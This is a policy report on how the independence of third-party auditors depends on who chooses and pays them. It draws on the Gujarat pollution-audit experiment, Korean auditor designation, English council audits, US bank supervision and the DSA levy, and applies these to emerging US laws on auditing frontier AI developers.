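| Auditors' passes in excess of back-checkers' passes, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Auditors' average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. They did not stop, since auditors still reported far more dust readings just below the limit than the back-checkers did.

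### What the plants emitted

About six months after the last audits, a survey team measured pollution at 408 of the 473 plants. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network the four researchers belong to, puts the reduction at 28%.

Nearly all of the drop in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The penalties imposed by the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) explain why. The GPCB threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where it was more than ten times the limit. An accurate audit report therefore put the worst polluters at much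 greater risk of these penalties than plants slightly over the limit.

This result is less secure than the one on honest reporting. It depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings, and capping those readings at the 99th percentile reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue for keeping them because other samples from the same plants were also far above average. Water pollution accounts for most of the effect, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

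About 30% of treatment plants filed no audit report each year, compared with 26% of control plants in one year and 36% in the other. Among plants that did file, the fall in pollution was smaller and not statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues take this as a sign that especially dirty control plants avoided filing. Making auditors independent doesn't help when companies can avoid the audit.

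They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about 1,300 dollars per plant and brought benefits worth 7,300 dollars, mostly from cleaner air and water. The benefit figure depends on strong assumptions about how much harm each unit of pollution does.

### The same firm under both systems

The experiment provides good evidence that the new system did more than attract better auditors. Nine of the 42 audit firms in the first year, and 15 of 34 in the second, worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when the researchers had assigned it to the plant than when the plant had hired it.

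That difference came from the auditor's incentives at each plant. It cannot have come from the firm's skill, equipment or general honesty, or simply from the firm having more money, since income from the assigned audits could also have paid for better work at its other clients.

The evidence is weaker in the strictest comparison, between each auditor's reading and a back-check of the same plant. Among firms that worked in both groups, the improvement was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for all firms, and was no longer statistically significant. The back-checks covered far fewer readings than the audit reports, so an uncertain estimate is unsurprising.

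The result also bears on whether auditors mislead knowingly. Bazerman and his colleagues argued that most bias is unconscious, but a firm that reports violations at assigned plants and invents narrow passes for its own clients in the same season must know what it is doing. The Gujarat experiment is therefore strong evidence of deliberate false reporting. It is much weaker evidence of the subtle leniency that may affect a large accounting firm or a platform's auditor, where staff do their tests and then judge the results too kindly.

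The old system's poor quality also limits the lesson. Its audits cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include, so almost any serious reform would probably have improved them. Reform would help less in a field where auditors already do most of the required work.

### What Gujarat kept

The GPCB had been involved in the experiment from the start, and it approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012. The new rules followed in January 2015. According to 3ie, which funded the study, they provide for random assignment, a predetermined fee and repeat checks by academic auditors. Software began making the assignments in March 2015, so that neither officials nor auditors could influence who audits which plant. Random allocation was still in use in April 2020, when the GPCB announced the coming year's draw in a notice reproduced in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB)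 Issues Office Orders On Allotment* (2020).

Two parts of the experiment are missing from J-PAL's and 3ie's accounts of the permanent scheme. J-PAL says that plants now pay a fixed cost for their audits, so the pool that the researchers filled is gone. Neither account mentions a bonus for accuracy. Because the researchers filled the pool, the experiment didn't test whether a government can collect a common fund from polluters who would rather not pay. The researchers also drew the auditors themselves and had no reason to favour any plant, so the experiment didn't test whether a public body can assign auditors without favouritism.

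The permanent scheme has had problems that random assignment could not solve. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 on plants such as power stations and refineries. Only six estimated a plant's total air emissions, and five of those estimates were wrong, according to *Other important issues*, a chapter of the CAG's 2022 review. Some of the auditors' measurements did not match the GPCB's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. The GPCB had not asked the auditors about the missing estimates, and the public could not read the reports.

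The state government replied that the legal limits apply to concentrations, not total amounts, which is a fair defence of the auditors on that point. CAG did not say whether the mismatched readings were too low, so its findings don't show that assigned auditors favoured the plants. They do show that the GPCB made little use of the reports. The state had abolished 223 of the GPCB's 728 posts in 2018, although the number of permits it oversaw had more than tripled since 2008.

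India has since extended random assignment of auditors to the whole country, under rules that the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued that August. But the rules also list audits that a project's own operator commissions. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) describes these as a way for industries to check their own compliance. If regulators accept them as proof of compliance, the old conflict of interest will return. In March 2026 the government named the agency that will run the scheme, and the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency* page says that application forms for auditors "will be available soon".

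### Taking the changes one at a time

Duflo and colleagues made all four changes together because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. They also doubted that each would work without the others. If the fee rose and nothing else changed, an auditor could keep the extra money or share it with the plant. Back-checks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win clients. An assigned auditor would have good reason to skip the work if the fee didn't cover it.

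Evidence from other industries helps most on the power to choose. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private testing stations in New York State. Drivers always chose and paid the station, but stations with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. State rules limited the price of a test, so leniency was one of the few ways to attract drivers.

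The researchers did not retest the cars, so they inferred leniency from pass rates, and districts with many stations may differ in other ways. Still, the study supports the idea that a customer's freedom to go elsewhere makes a tester lenient even when payment arrangements don't change. It also counts against paying for audits with vouchers, since auditors who can't compete on price would have more reason to compete on leniency.

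There is less evidence that who pays matters on its own. The Gujarat experiment introduced the common pool along with other changes, so it cannot show the pool's separate effect. The best outside evidence comes from inspections of working conditions at supplier factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these inspections and found that inspectors reported fewer violations when the factory paid than when its customer did.

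This is a correlation, and factories that pay for their own inspections may simply be better run. The study also has no back-checks, so a longer list of violations is only a rough sign of a more accurate inspection. Inspectors with less training or experience reported fewer violations, and so did those who had inspected the same factory before. Assignment and pooling don't address these problems, since an auditor drawn by lot can still be badly trained or stay too long with the same company.

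How much the auditor is paid is a separate question from who pays. The old fee did not cover the work, and no independence rule can make an auditor lose money on every honest report. But a higher fee alone would not have been enough. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than not taking them, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the average fee for a control plant. An auditor who took the new fee and invented the readings would have done better than an honest one, unless something else made cheating risky.

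The accuracy bonus may have led auditors to report more pollution, but its effect is hard to isolate. When the bonus began, at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the treatment group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. The researchers had introduced the other changes a year earlier, which makes the bonus's effect easier to see. But when they introduced the bonus, they also showed each auditor how the accuracy formula scored its first-year readings, and they drew new assignments. Some auditors may have improved because they had seen their scores.

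The bonus paid the most accurate auditors 17,500 rupees more per audit than the least accurate. That would persuade an auditor who had already taken the readings to report them truthfully, but it is less than the 26,000 rupees an auditor saved by not taking them, so the bonus can't explain all the honest work. Assigned auditors were already reporting higher pollution in the first year, without any bonus, probably because they thought they could lose future assignments or their certificate if back-checks went badly.

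The experiment also gives some direct evidence on back-checks. When the colleges began to back-check control plants, auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate at other control plants, which still chose and paid their auditors. In the treatment group, where auditors already expected to be checked, a recent back-check made no difference. Duflo and colleagues call this result tentative, but it is the study's only evidence on the effect of checking alone.

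A separate trial suggests that it matters whom the regulator checks. The researchers had retired GPCB staff inspect plants more often, raising the usual number of inspections from two a year to four. The GPCB cited more plants for violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues think the threat of punishment was too remote, because several steps lay between an inspection and a sanction. The extra visits gave the regulator information about the plants visited, whereas back-checks put pressure on an auditor at every plant it covers.

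That pressure depends on how many audits a firm does. Suppose a firm audits ten plants, visits each three times, and invents every reading. If each visit has a 20% chance of a back-check, the firm has about a 0.1% chance of avoiding them all. A firm that makes two visits a year has a 64% chance. Repeated visits also help to separate dishonesty from bad luck. One mismatch proves little, because a plant's emissions can change in the ten days between an audit and a back-check. Over many visits, an honest auditor's errors should roughly cancel out, while a lenient auditor's will mostly understate emissions.

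Back-checks were also easy to do in Gujarat because a second person can measure pollution with the same equipment. An opinion on whether a platform has done enough about its risks can't be checked in quite the same way, because two honest auditors may disagree. Which tests of AI models can be repeated is a separate question. The checkers also have to be independent. The engineering colleges that did the back-checks were not allowed to audit these plants, so they could not gain clients by discrediting an auditor or by going easy on one. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might weaken over time if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

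The evidence for the individual changes is therefore uneven. Random assignment has the best support from outside Gujarat and back-checks have the best support from inside it, although neither has had a clean test alone. The bonus seems useful, but it only works where back-checks measure accuracy. Pooling has the least support. A government that could afford only two of the four changes would do best to assign auditors at random and back-check their work, and to set a fee that covers the cost of the audit, whoever pays it.

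## How public appointment and levies have worked

The Gujarat experiment left open whether a government can appoint auditors every year and make the audited organisations pay for them. South Korea does this for listed companies and England does it for local councils. American bank supervisors and the European Commission do not hire auditors this way, but they are funded by fees from the companies they oversee, so their experience shows whether a publicly collected fee creates the same pressure to favour the payer as a private one.

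### Korea's six years of choice and three of assignment

Korea has assigned auditors to companies that seemed likely to manipulate their accounts since 1991, according to Ryu's *The Effect Of Auditor Designation On Audit Opinion*. Designation became a general rule after the audit firm Anjin overlooked a 5.7 trillion won fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering. Under a law in force since November 2018, a listed company that has chosen its own auditor for six years in a row must accept one designated by the Financial Services Commission (FSC), the country's financial regulator, for the next three.

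The regulator allocates companies by formula instead of by lot. It begins with the largest companies and gives each audit firm a score based on the number and experience of its accountants. The score falls each time the firm receives a company, so big firms get more of the work but not all of it. A firm can raise its share by hiring accountants, but not by pleasing officials or companies. The formula gives little weight to whether a firm knows the company's industry. The company then negotiates the fee with the designated firm and pays the firm directly.

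In theory, this removes most of the pressure to be lenient. Korean listed companies have to appoint an auditor for three years at a time, so an auditor in its first three years hopes for three more. With the figures from the earlier invented example, the penalty needed to deter leniency in those first three years would be 15 million euros, compared with 40 million for an auditor that the company could dismiss every year. In the next six years no penalty would be needed, as long as neither the outgoing auditor nor the designated one hopes to win the company back later.

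The measured effect on audit quality is much less clear. Nobody repeats Korean audits as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, so researchers infer quality from published accounts. A common measure is discretionary accruals, the part of a company's profit that comes from accounting estimates and is not explained by its ordinary business. Large discretionary accruals suggest that the auditor let managers distort the figures.

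*Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (2021) studied the older scheme for risky companies by comparing the same companies in years with and without a designated auditor. Designated auditors did no better on accruals, worked no more hours, and gave no more modified opinions. Companies were also no less likely to narrowly meet their profit targets. One possible reason is that designations were often short, so an auditor might still have hoped that the company would hire it afterwards.

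Studies of the general rule disagree. A Korean study of its first three years, *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, found that audit quality fell on average at companies with designated auditors but rose where the previous auditor had served for six years or more. A second Korean study, *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과*, compared the change in audit quality at designated companies with the change at others and found a significant improvement, larger at companies with more skilled accounting staff. Kim and Kim's *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* also reports better accounts, measured mainly by how much companies smoothed their profits from year to year. An evaluation that the FSC commissioned from the Korean Accounting Association found no clear improvement, according to Asia Business Daily's *[Dimmed Accounting Reform] ①*.

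Part of the disagreement probably arises because every designated auditor is also a new auditor. An auditor's first three years with a company are likely to be the weakest, as in Italy, and a Korean designation lasts exactly three. The public therefore gets an independent auditor only during the years when that auditor knows the company least. This would explain why designation seems to help most where the previous auditor had stayed long enough to grow comfortable. The Korean study that found this pattern proposes limiting designation to companies that have kept the same auditor for at least six years. At present, companies that have changed auditors more recently must also accept a designated one.

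The cost is easier to see. The average audit fee of a listed company rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views*. Designation was not the only cause, because the same reform introduced standard audit hours and audits of companies' internal controls. But the regulator chose the auditor and left the company to negotiate the fee, and a company that cannot refuse its auditor is in a weak position to bargain.

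Companies also complained that auditors demanded too many documents and that each change of auditor took up their time. At one point, more than half of listed companies had a designated auditor, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. Six years of choice followed by three of designation would put only a third of companies in that position at any one time, so the older rule for risky companies, which the reform had widened, must account for most of the rest.

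Companies asked the government to abolish the general rule. The Accounting Association suggested a longer period of free choice, since it had found no difference in audit quality between six years and nine, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*. The FSC kept the six-plus-three cycle, as Asia Business Daily's *[Exclusive] Periodic Auditor Appointment System '6+3' Remains Unchanged After Surgery* reported in March 2023. In 2024 it announced that companies with strong audit committees would be able to postpone designation. This may be reasonable, but it requires the regulator to judge the quality of audit committees and gives companies an exception to lobby for.

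### English councils and the fee that was too low

Until 2015 a national body called the Audit Commission appointed the auditors of English councils, set their fees and did some of the audits with its own staff. Ministers announced its abolition in 2010 and wanted councils to appoint their own auditors. The councils' association, the LGA, responded by setting up a company called Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA) to appoint auditors for them. Councils could opt out, but about 98% joined.

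Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA) puts council audits out to tender, assigns a firm to each council and sets a scale fee. Councils pay PSAA, and PSAA pays the firms. An auditor therefore cannot lose a council's work by criticising the council. PSAA is the closest working example of a pooled fund with assignment, the arrangement that Kalkar and colleagues propose for AI.

Local audits in England fell badly behind. The National Audit Office's *Progress update* (2023) reports that 9% of local bodies received an audit opinion in time to publish their 2020-21 accounts by the deadline, and 12% did so for 2021-22. The government's *Addressing the local audit backlog in England* puts the figure for 2022-23 at 1%, measured against the original deadline. Deadlines moved during these years, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Overdue opinions peaked at 918 on 30 September 2023, according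 to Grant Thornton's *After the backstop*. The system covers close to 500 bodies, so the average body was almost two years behind.

In autumn 2024 the government legislated to clear the backlog. It set "backstop" dates by which councils had to publish audited accounts, and an auditor who had not finished by then had to publish a disclaimer of opinion. More than 200 authorities received at least one, according to Grant Thornton, one of the audit suppliers. The backstops "successfully cleared the backlog" of opinions, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard (2026), but much of the missing work was never done. For 2024-25, auditors still disclaimed their opinion on 188 bodies, or 41% of the total, according to ICAEW's *More local government bodies receive disclaimed audit opinions* (2026). A disclaimer also makes the next year's audit harder, because that year's figures start from unchecked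 balances.

Reports have identified several causes. Sir Tony Redmond's 2020 review for the government concluded that fees were at least 25% lower than a proper local audit required. PSAA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* says the problems began in 2018 and points to regulatory reforms and limited capacity. The government's guidance, *Local audit reform*, also cites fragmented oversight. One body appointed the auditors, another licensed them and inspected the smaller audits, and the Financial Reporting Council inspected the major ones, but nobody was responsible for whether the system as a whole could deliver.

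The evidence points to the fees, rather than central appointment, as the cause of the late audits in England. The Audit Commission also appointed auditors centrally, and late audits were rare in its time. In Scotland and Wales, public bodies appoint the auditors of councils too, and use their own staff for much or all of the work. The Audit Reform Lab studied more than 300 English councils from 2018 to 2024 and found that English audits performed notably worse than Scottish and Welsh ones. All three countries appoint auditors centrally, so central appointment cannot explain the difference.

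Audit fees for English councils fell by about 65% in total over three rounds of cuts. The Audit Commission cut its fees by about 40% in 2012, when it outsourced the audits its own staff had done, and by about another 25% in 2015. Fees fell by a further 23% under the contracts that PSAA awarded from 2018. Meanwhile, the audits required more work, because the Financial Reporting Council demanded more evidence after Carillion collapsed, and councils had been buying commercial property and setting up companies that were hard to value.

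When a fixed fee covers at most three-quarters of the work, an auditor can do less or take longer. Gujarat's auditors, whose work nobody repeated, did less. In England, inspectors could fine auditors for inadequate audit files, so the underfunding seems to have led to delays instead. Inspection stopped auditors from hiding the problem, but it could not fix the shortage of accountants.

Low fees were one cause of the audit backlog. The pandemic also slowed work, and some councils produced poor accounts late. Prices rose by about 150% when PSAA tendered again in 2022, but the backlog kept growing for another year. Firms that had lost money on council work had cut back the teams that did it, and public-sector auditors take years to train.

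Central appointment seems to have protected auditors' independence, although nobody has tested this directly. In October 2020, for example, Grant Thornton issued a public report strongly criticising the finances of Croydon, a London borough it audited, shortly before the council in effect declared itself bankrupt. There is little evidence that councils could choose a more lenient auditor. However, they had influence through their own association, which had founded the body that set the fees, and every council saved money when those fees were low.

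The government is replacing PSAA with a new public body, the Local Audit Office, which will bring together functions now spread among several organisations. According to Hansard (2025), ministers planned in December 2025 to establish it in autumn 2026, and all the existing firms had agreed to extend their contracts to the end of 2029-30. *Local Audit Office chair appointment* names Bill Butler, who previously chaired PSAA, as the office's first chair. The Audit Reform Lab wants the office to carry out audits itself, as an alternative to the few private firms in the market, but the LGA worries that this would make it very large. England's experience supports the Lab, because PSAA had no auditors of its own and could do little when the firms it hired fell behind.

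### Supervisors whose income can leave

The US Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings banks and got almost all its funding from their fees, with larger banks paying more. American banks could to some extent choose their supervisor, because a bank that changed its charter, or legal form, usually moved to a different supervisor and paid its fees there. In March 2007 Countrywide, the country's biggest mortgage lender, gave up its national bank charter and moved to the OTS.

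Washington Mutual was the largest client of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and supplied between 12% and 15% of its revenue, according to a US Senate subcommittee's 2011 report on the financial crisis. The OTS's director called the bank "my largest constituent" in an email. OTS examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, but the agency kept the bank's overall rating at 2, the second best of five, until 2008 and took no strong enforcement action in time. In September 2008 Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the OTS in 2010.

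As at Enron, staff saw the problems but those in charge did not act on them. The OTS's reliance on bank fees is a plausible reason, but not the only one. The OTS also favored light supervision as a matter of policy, and the Federal Reserve, which does not depend on bank fees, missed dangerous weaknesses at other large banks.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compares state and federal supervisors, who take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Banks do not choose the examiner or the date, and both supervisors use the same rating scale, so differences in ratings reflect the supervisor rather than the bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners, who later reversed some of the federal downgrades. Banks reported more capital and lower profits after federal examinations, and states with lenient supervisors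 had more bank failures.

State supervisors also generally charge banks for examinations, while the federal agencies in this programme do not. But the study does not show that fees caused the leniency. It found no support for the idea that state supervisors acted out of self-interest, such as the hope of a job in banking. They seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. A publicly funded examiner could give the local economy the same weight.

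The OTS was vulnerable because the companies that funded it could switch to another regulator. Suppose one company supplies 15 million dollars of a regulator's 100 million dollar budget, and a harsh report raises the chance that it will switch by 20 percentage points. The report then costs the regulator 3 million dollars on average, enough to pay about 20 examiners 150,000 dollars each. If the law names a single collector, the company owes the same sum however harsh the report is. It can still sue, lobby or leave the country, but it cannot move its fee to a more lenient regulator. American audit firms cannot switch away from the PCAOB either, and neither can the listed companies whose fees fund it.

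### The levy under the Digital Services Act

Article 43 of the DSA lets the European Commission charge this kind of levy to pay for its supervision of the largest platforms. The Commission estimates its costs for the coming year and divides them among the designated services in proportion to their monthly users in the EU. The total depends on these costs, so the Commission's budget does not grow just because the platforms do.

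No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year, a cap that the European Commission (2023) restated in its draft rules. The other providers cover the shortfall. Suppose four services with equal numbers of users owe 60 million euros in total, or 15 million each. If the fourth made a loss, it pays nothing and the others' shares rise to 20 million each. If the third's cap is 12 million, the first two pay 24 million each. CCIA (2023), a trade group for technology companies, objected to this arrangement before the Commission adopted it. The objection is fair, because a platform that loses money can need as much supervision as a profitable one.

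| Fee collected in | Pays for costs in | Amount, million euros | Spent, million euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2025 | 58.2 | 42.6 |
| 2025 | 2026 | 54.8 | Not yet reported |
| 2026 | 2027 | 42.9 (estimate, after credit for the 2025 surplus) | Not yet reported |

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) attributes the underspending in 2025 mainly to late recruitment. About 138 full-time staff worked on the tasks that the fee covers, and the Commission plans for 270 in 2027, according to its *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation of the amount* (2026). Every provider paid its 2025 fee on time, including those suing over it. Hiring has therefore limited the Commission's supervision more than collecting the fee has.

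Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports that Meta put its own fee for 2024 at 11 million euros. That would be about a fifth of the total collected that year, a larger share than Washington Mutual's at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The Commission has still opened proceedings against Meta, which cannot move to another EU supervisor under the Digital Services Act.

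The companies have challenged the calculation instead. Providers counted their users in different ways and some kept their figures confidential, so the Commission used estimates from two data firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. It described its method in an annex to each fee decision. Meta and TikTok sued, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting their 2023 fees.

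In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission on a narrow point. It accepted that the Commission could use a common method and outside data to count users. But because the number of users determines the fee, the Court held that the method had to be in a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block. The Commission had put the method in an annex, which avoided that scrutiny. The Court was not persuaded by the Commission's argument that a detailed method would need updating every year.

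The Court found no fault with the duty to pay, which comes from the DSA itself. It also kept the annulled decisions in force until the Commission corrected them, for up to 12 months after the judgment became final, because immediate refunds could have left the Commission without money for supervision. The Commission called the ruling a "purely formal correction", according to PYMNTS's *EU Court Tells Commission to Redraft Digital Services Act Fee Rules* (2025).

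If the fault was only formal, the Commission could have fixed it with a new delegated act. It appealed instead. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment* dates the appeal in Meta's case to 20 November 2025, and the Commission appealed in TikTok's case the same day. The appeals keep the judgments from becoming final, so the 12 months have not begun. In February 2026, *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had made the counting method a lower priority. The Commission's estimate of the 2027 fees, published in June 2026, still relied on the 2023 rules.

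More lawsuits followed, and by the end of March 2026, 11 cases over the fee were pending, two of them appeals by the Commission. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that the newer cases also challenge the use of a whole group's profits to calculate the cap. The fee is tiny for companies of this size, so they probably sue because it recurs every year and because a win limits what the Commission can do by simple decision.

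Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that in August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and Roblox and Reddit as very large platforms. OpenAI will therefore be subject to both the audit duty and the levy. Because the levy is capped by profit, OpenAI will pay no fee if its accounts show a loss for the previous year, and the other providers will pay for supervising ChatGPT. A levy capped this way suits mature platforms better than AI developers, which may spend far more than they earn for years.

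### Legal basis, fee level and control of the budget

A levy to pay auditors would need a firmer legal basis than the DSA fee had. Payers will challenge any figure that a regulator can adjust on its own, so the statute or a delegated act should set out the formula, the data source and the rules for loss-making companies. The statute itself should impose the duty to pay, because the DSA did so and that persuaded the General Court to leave the collected fees with the Commission. The fund should also collect the levy a year ahead, as the Commission does, and hold a reserve. Contract auditors are more exposed than civil servants to a gap in funding, because a firm that goes unpaid for a few months will move its staff to other clients.

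Korea and England made opposite mistakes in setting audit fees. Korea left the fee to a negotiation that the company could not refuse, while England fixed it for years on the basis of low bids. It would be better for the appointing body to estimate the hours for each audit, set an hourly rate and revise both every year. It should treat late reports and a falling number of bidders as signs that the rate is too low, and raise it before firms disband their teams. Paying somewhat too much is safer than paying too little. A fund that overpays by 10% on audits worth $100 million a year wastes $10 million a year, whereas England has spent years rebuilding its supply of auditors and still lacks an opinion on two-fifths of its local bodies.

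Whoever approves the budget should neither pay the levy nor spend it. The councils' own association set up Public Sector Audit Appointments, and the Office of Thrift Supervision could lose part of its income with each bank that left. The European Commission is better protected from the companies it charges, since the platforms have no say in the total and cannot move to another collector. The fees are earmarked for supervision under the Digital Services Act, and the Commission has to report what it spent and credit any surplus to a later year. But it estimates its own costs, and the EU's yearly budget procedure is the main outside check on them. An audit fund would need the same protection from the companies. It would also need closer scrutiny of its spending, because it would decide which audit firms receive the money.

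## What is different about auditing frontier AI developers

Korea and England could draw on large accounting professions, even when too few firms wanted the work. Frontier AI, by contrast, has a handful of developers and hardly any independent evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate frontier models. Despite this shortage, lawmakers have begun to write rules for these audits, most of which let the developer hire its own auditor.

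### The rules so far

Illinois became the first American state to require audits of frontier AI developers when SB 315 became law in mid-2026. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has met its obligations under the Act and to assess its internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI, but neither requires an audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) likens the new duty to the one in the DSA. Both let the audited company pick the auditor, which is a weakness.

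California took the opposite approach and regulated the auditors without requiring an audit. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, tells a state agency to designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) using criteria that the agency must develop by 2028. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses but bars pay that depends on the result. No developer has to hire an IVO, and Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the scheme voluntary in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A developer that does hire one can show the audit to a court if someone sues over harm, although the court need not treat it as conclusive.

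The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell an audit of compliance with California's AI rules without registering, and the agency can remove an auditor for misconduct and refer the case to the Attorney General. Early drafts would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans this only while the audit is under way, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor can therefore write a favorable report and take a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

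In Congress, Representative Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with sponsors from both parties. It was still in committee that September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would require a yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework if the developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. Developers that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also need continuous assessment by a licensed IVO.

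Two further schemes are voluntary. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must let independent outsiders evaluate their models, at least when they can find qualified evaluators. In return, the EU presumes that they comply with its AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and the Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

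In the table, "unclear" means that published summaries do not settle the point, and "no rule" means that the text itself sets no rule on it.

| Scheme | Status | Chooses the auditor | Pays | Result-based fees | Gets the report first | Can dismiss | Checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, in use | Developer | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
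| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Unclear | Developer | Unclear | Unclear |
| California SB 813 | Law, no duty to be audited | Developer | Developer, at market rates | Banned | No rule | No rule | State agency |
| California AB 1405 | Law, registration from 2029 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Audited company | Unclear | State agency |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly compliance audit | Bill in committee | Developer | Developer | Banned | Developer | No rule | No rule |
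| FRONTIER Act, licensed IVO | Bill in committee | Developer, from licensed IVOs | No rule, presumably developer | Left to regulations | Government and developer together | No rule | Commerce Department |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

None of these schemes is known to assign auditors or pool their fees. According to the technology vendor Carahsoft, the Illinois scheme bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days and send it to two state offices.

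### What the FRONTIER Act would and would not change

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is the most detailed of these schemes. It requires an IVO to report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to say what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO has a week to judge whether that is enough. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model.

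The developer could still replace an IVO after an unwelcome report. The bill has no rule on dismissal, renewal or rotation, and it does not require a developer to explain why it changed IVOs. Dismissal would mainly warn the next IVO, since the government would already have the report.

The bill also protects the IVO from most lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only over death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A company that lost its property could not sue the IVO at all. This addresses Fathom's concern that open-ended liability keeps evaluators out of the market, but it leaves losing its licence as the main penalty an IVO faces for leniency.

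That penalty may not be enough. Suppose an IVO has three clients and expects 2 million dollars of profit a year from each for eight years, so each client is worth 16 million and the licence 48 million. If an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing a client by 50 percentage points, it lowers the IVO's expected profit by 8 million. Leniency is then more profitable unless the chance of being caught exceeds 8 in 48, or about 17%. The bill lets the Under Secretary of Commerce who would run the scheme order repeat assessments to "reproduce or validate" findings. If officials repeated one assessment in four and a repeat exposed leniency 70% of the time, the chance of being caught would be 17.5%, barely above that threshold. The bill does not set a minimum number of repeats or require a different IVO to carry them out.

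The government must revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO verified turns out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This tempts IVOs to protect themselves by attaching a long list of recommendations to every report, much as DSA auditors preferred "positive with comments" to a clear verdict.

Under the standard, an IVO would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An expert on biological weapons has no special skill in estimating those benefits, so the IVO may rely on an estimate that the developer readily supplies.

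The bill would also override state laws that impose obligations on developers concerning third-party audits. Illinois would lose its audit requirement, but California's two laws would probably survive because their obligations fall on auditors. The developers covered would get a single set of rules. A sponsor quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) expects the bill to cover only a "handful" of companies.

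### Access as a form of payment

A financial auditor mainly needs its client's books and answers to its questions. An AI evaluator also needs access to the model and large amounts of computing time to run it. The developer can provide both for free or withhold them, so an evaluator that takes no fee may still depend on the company it evaluates.

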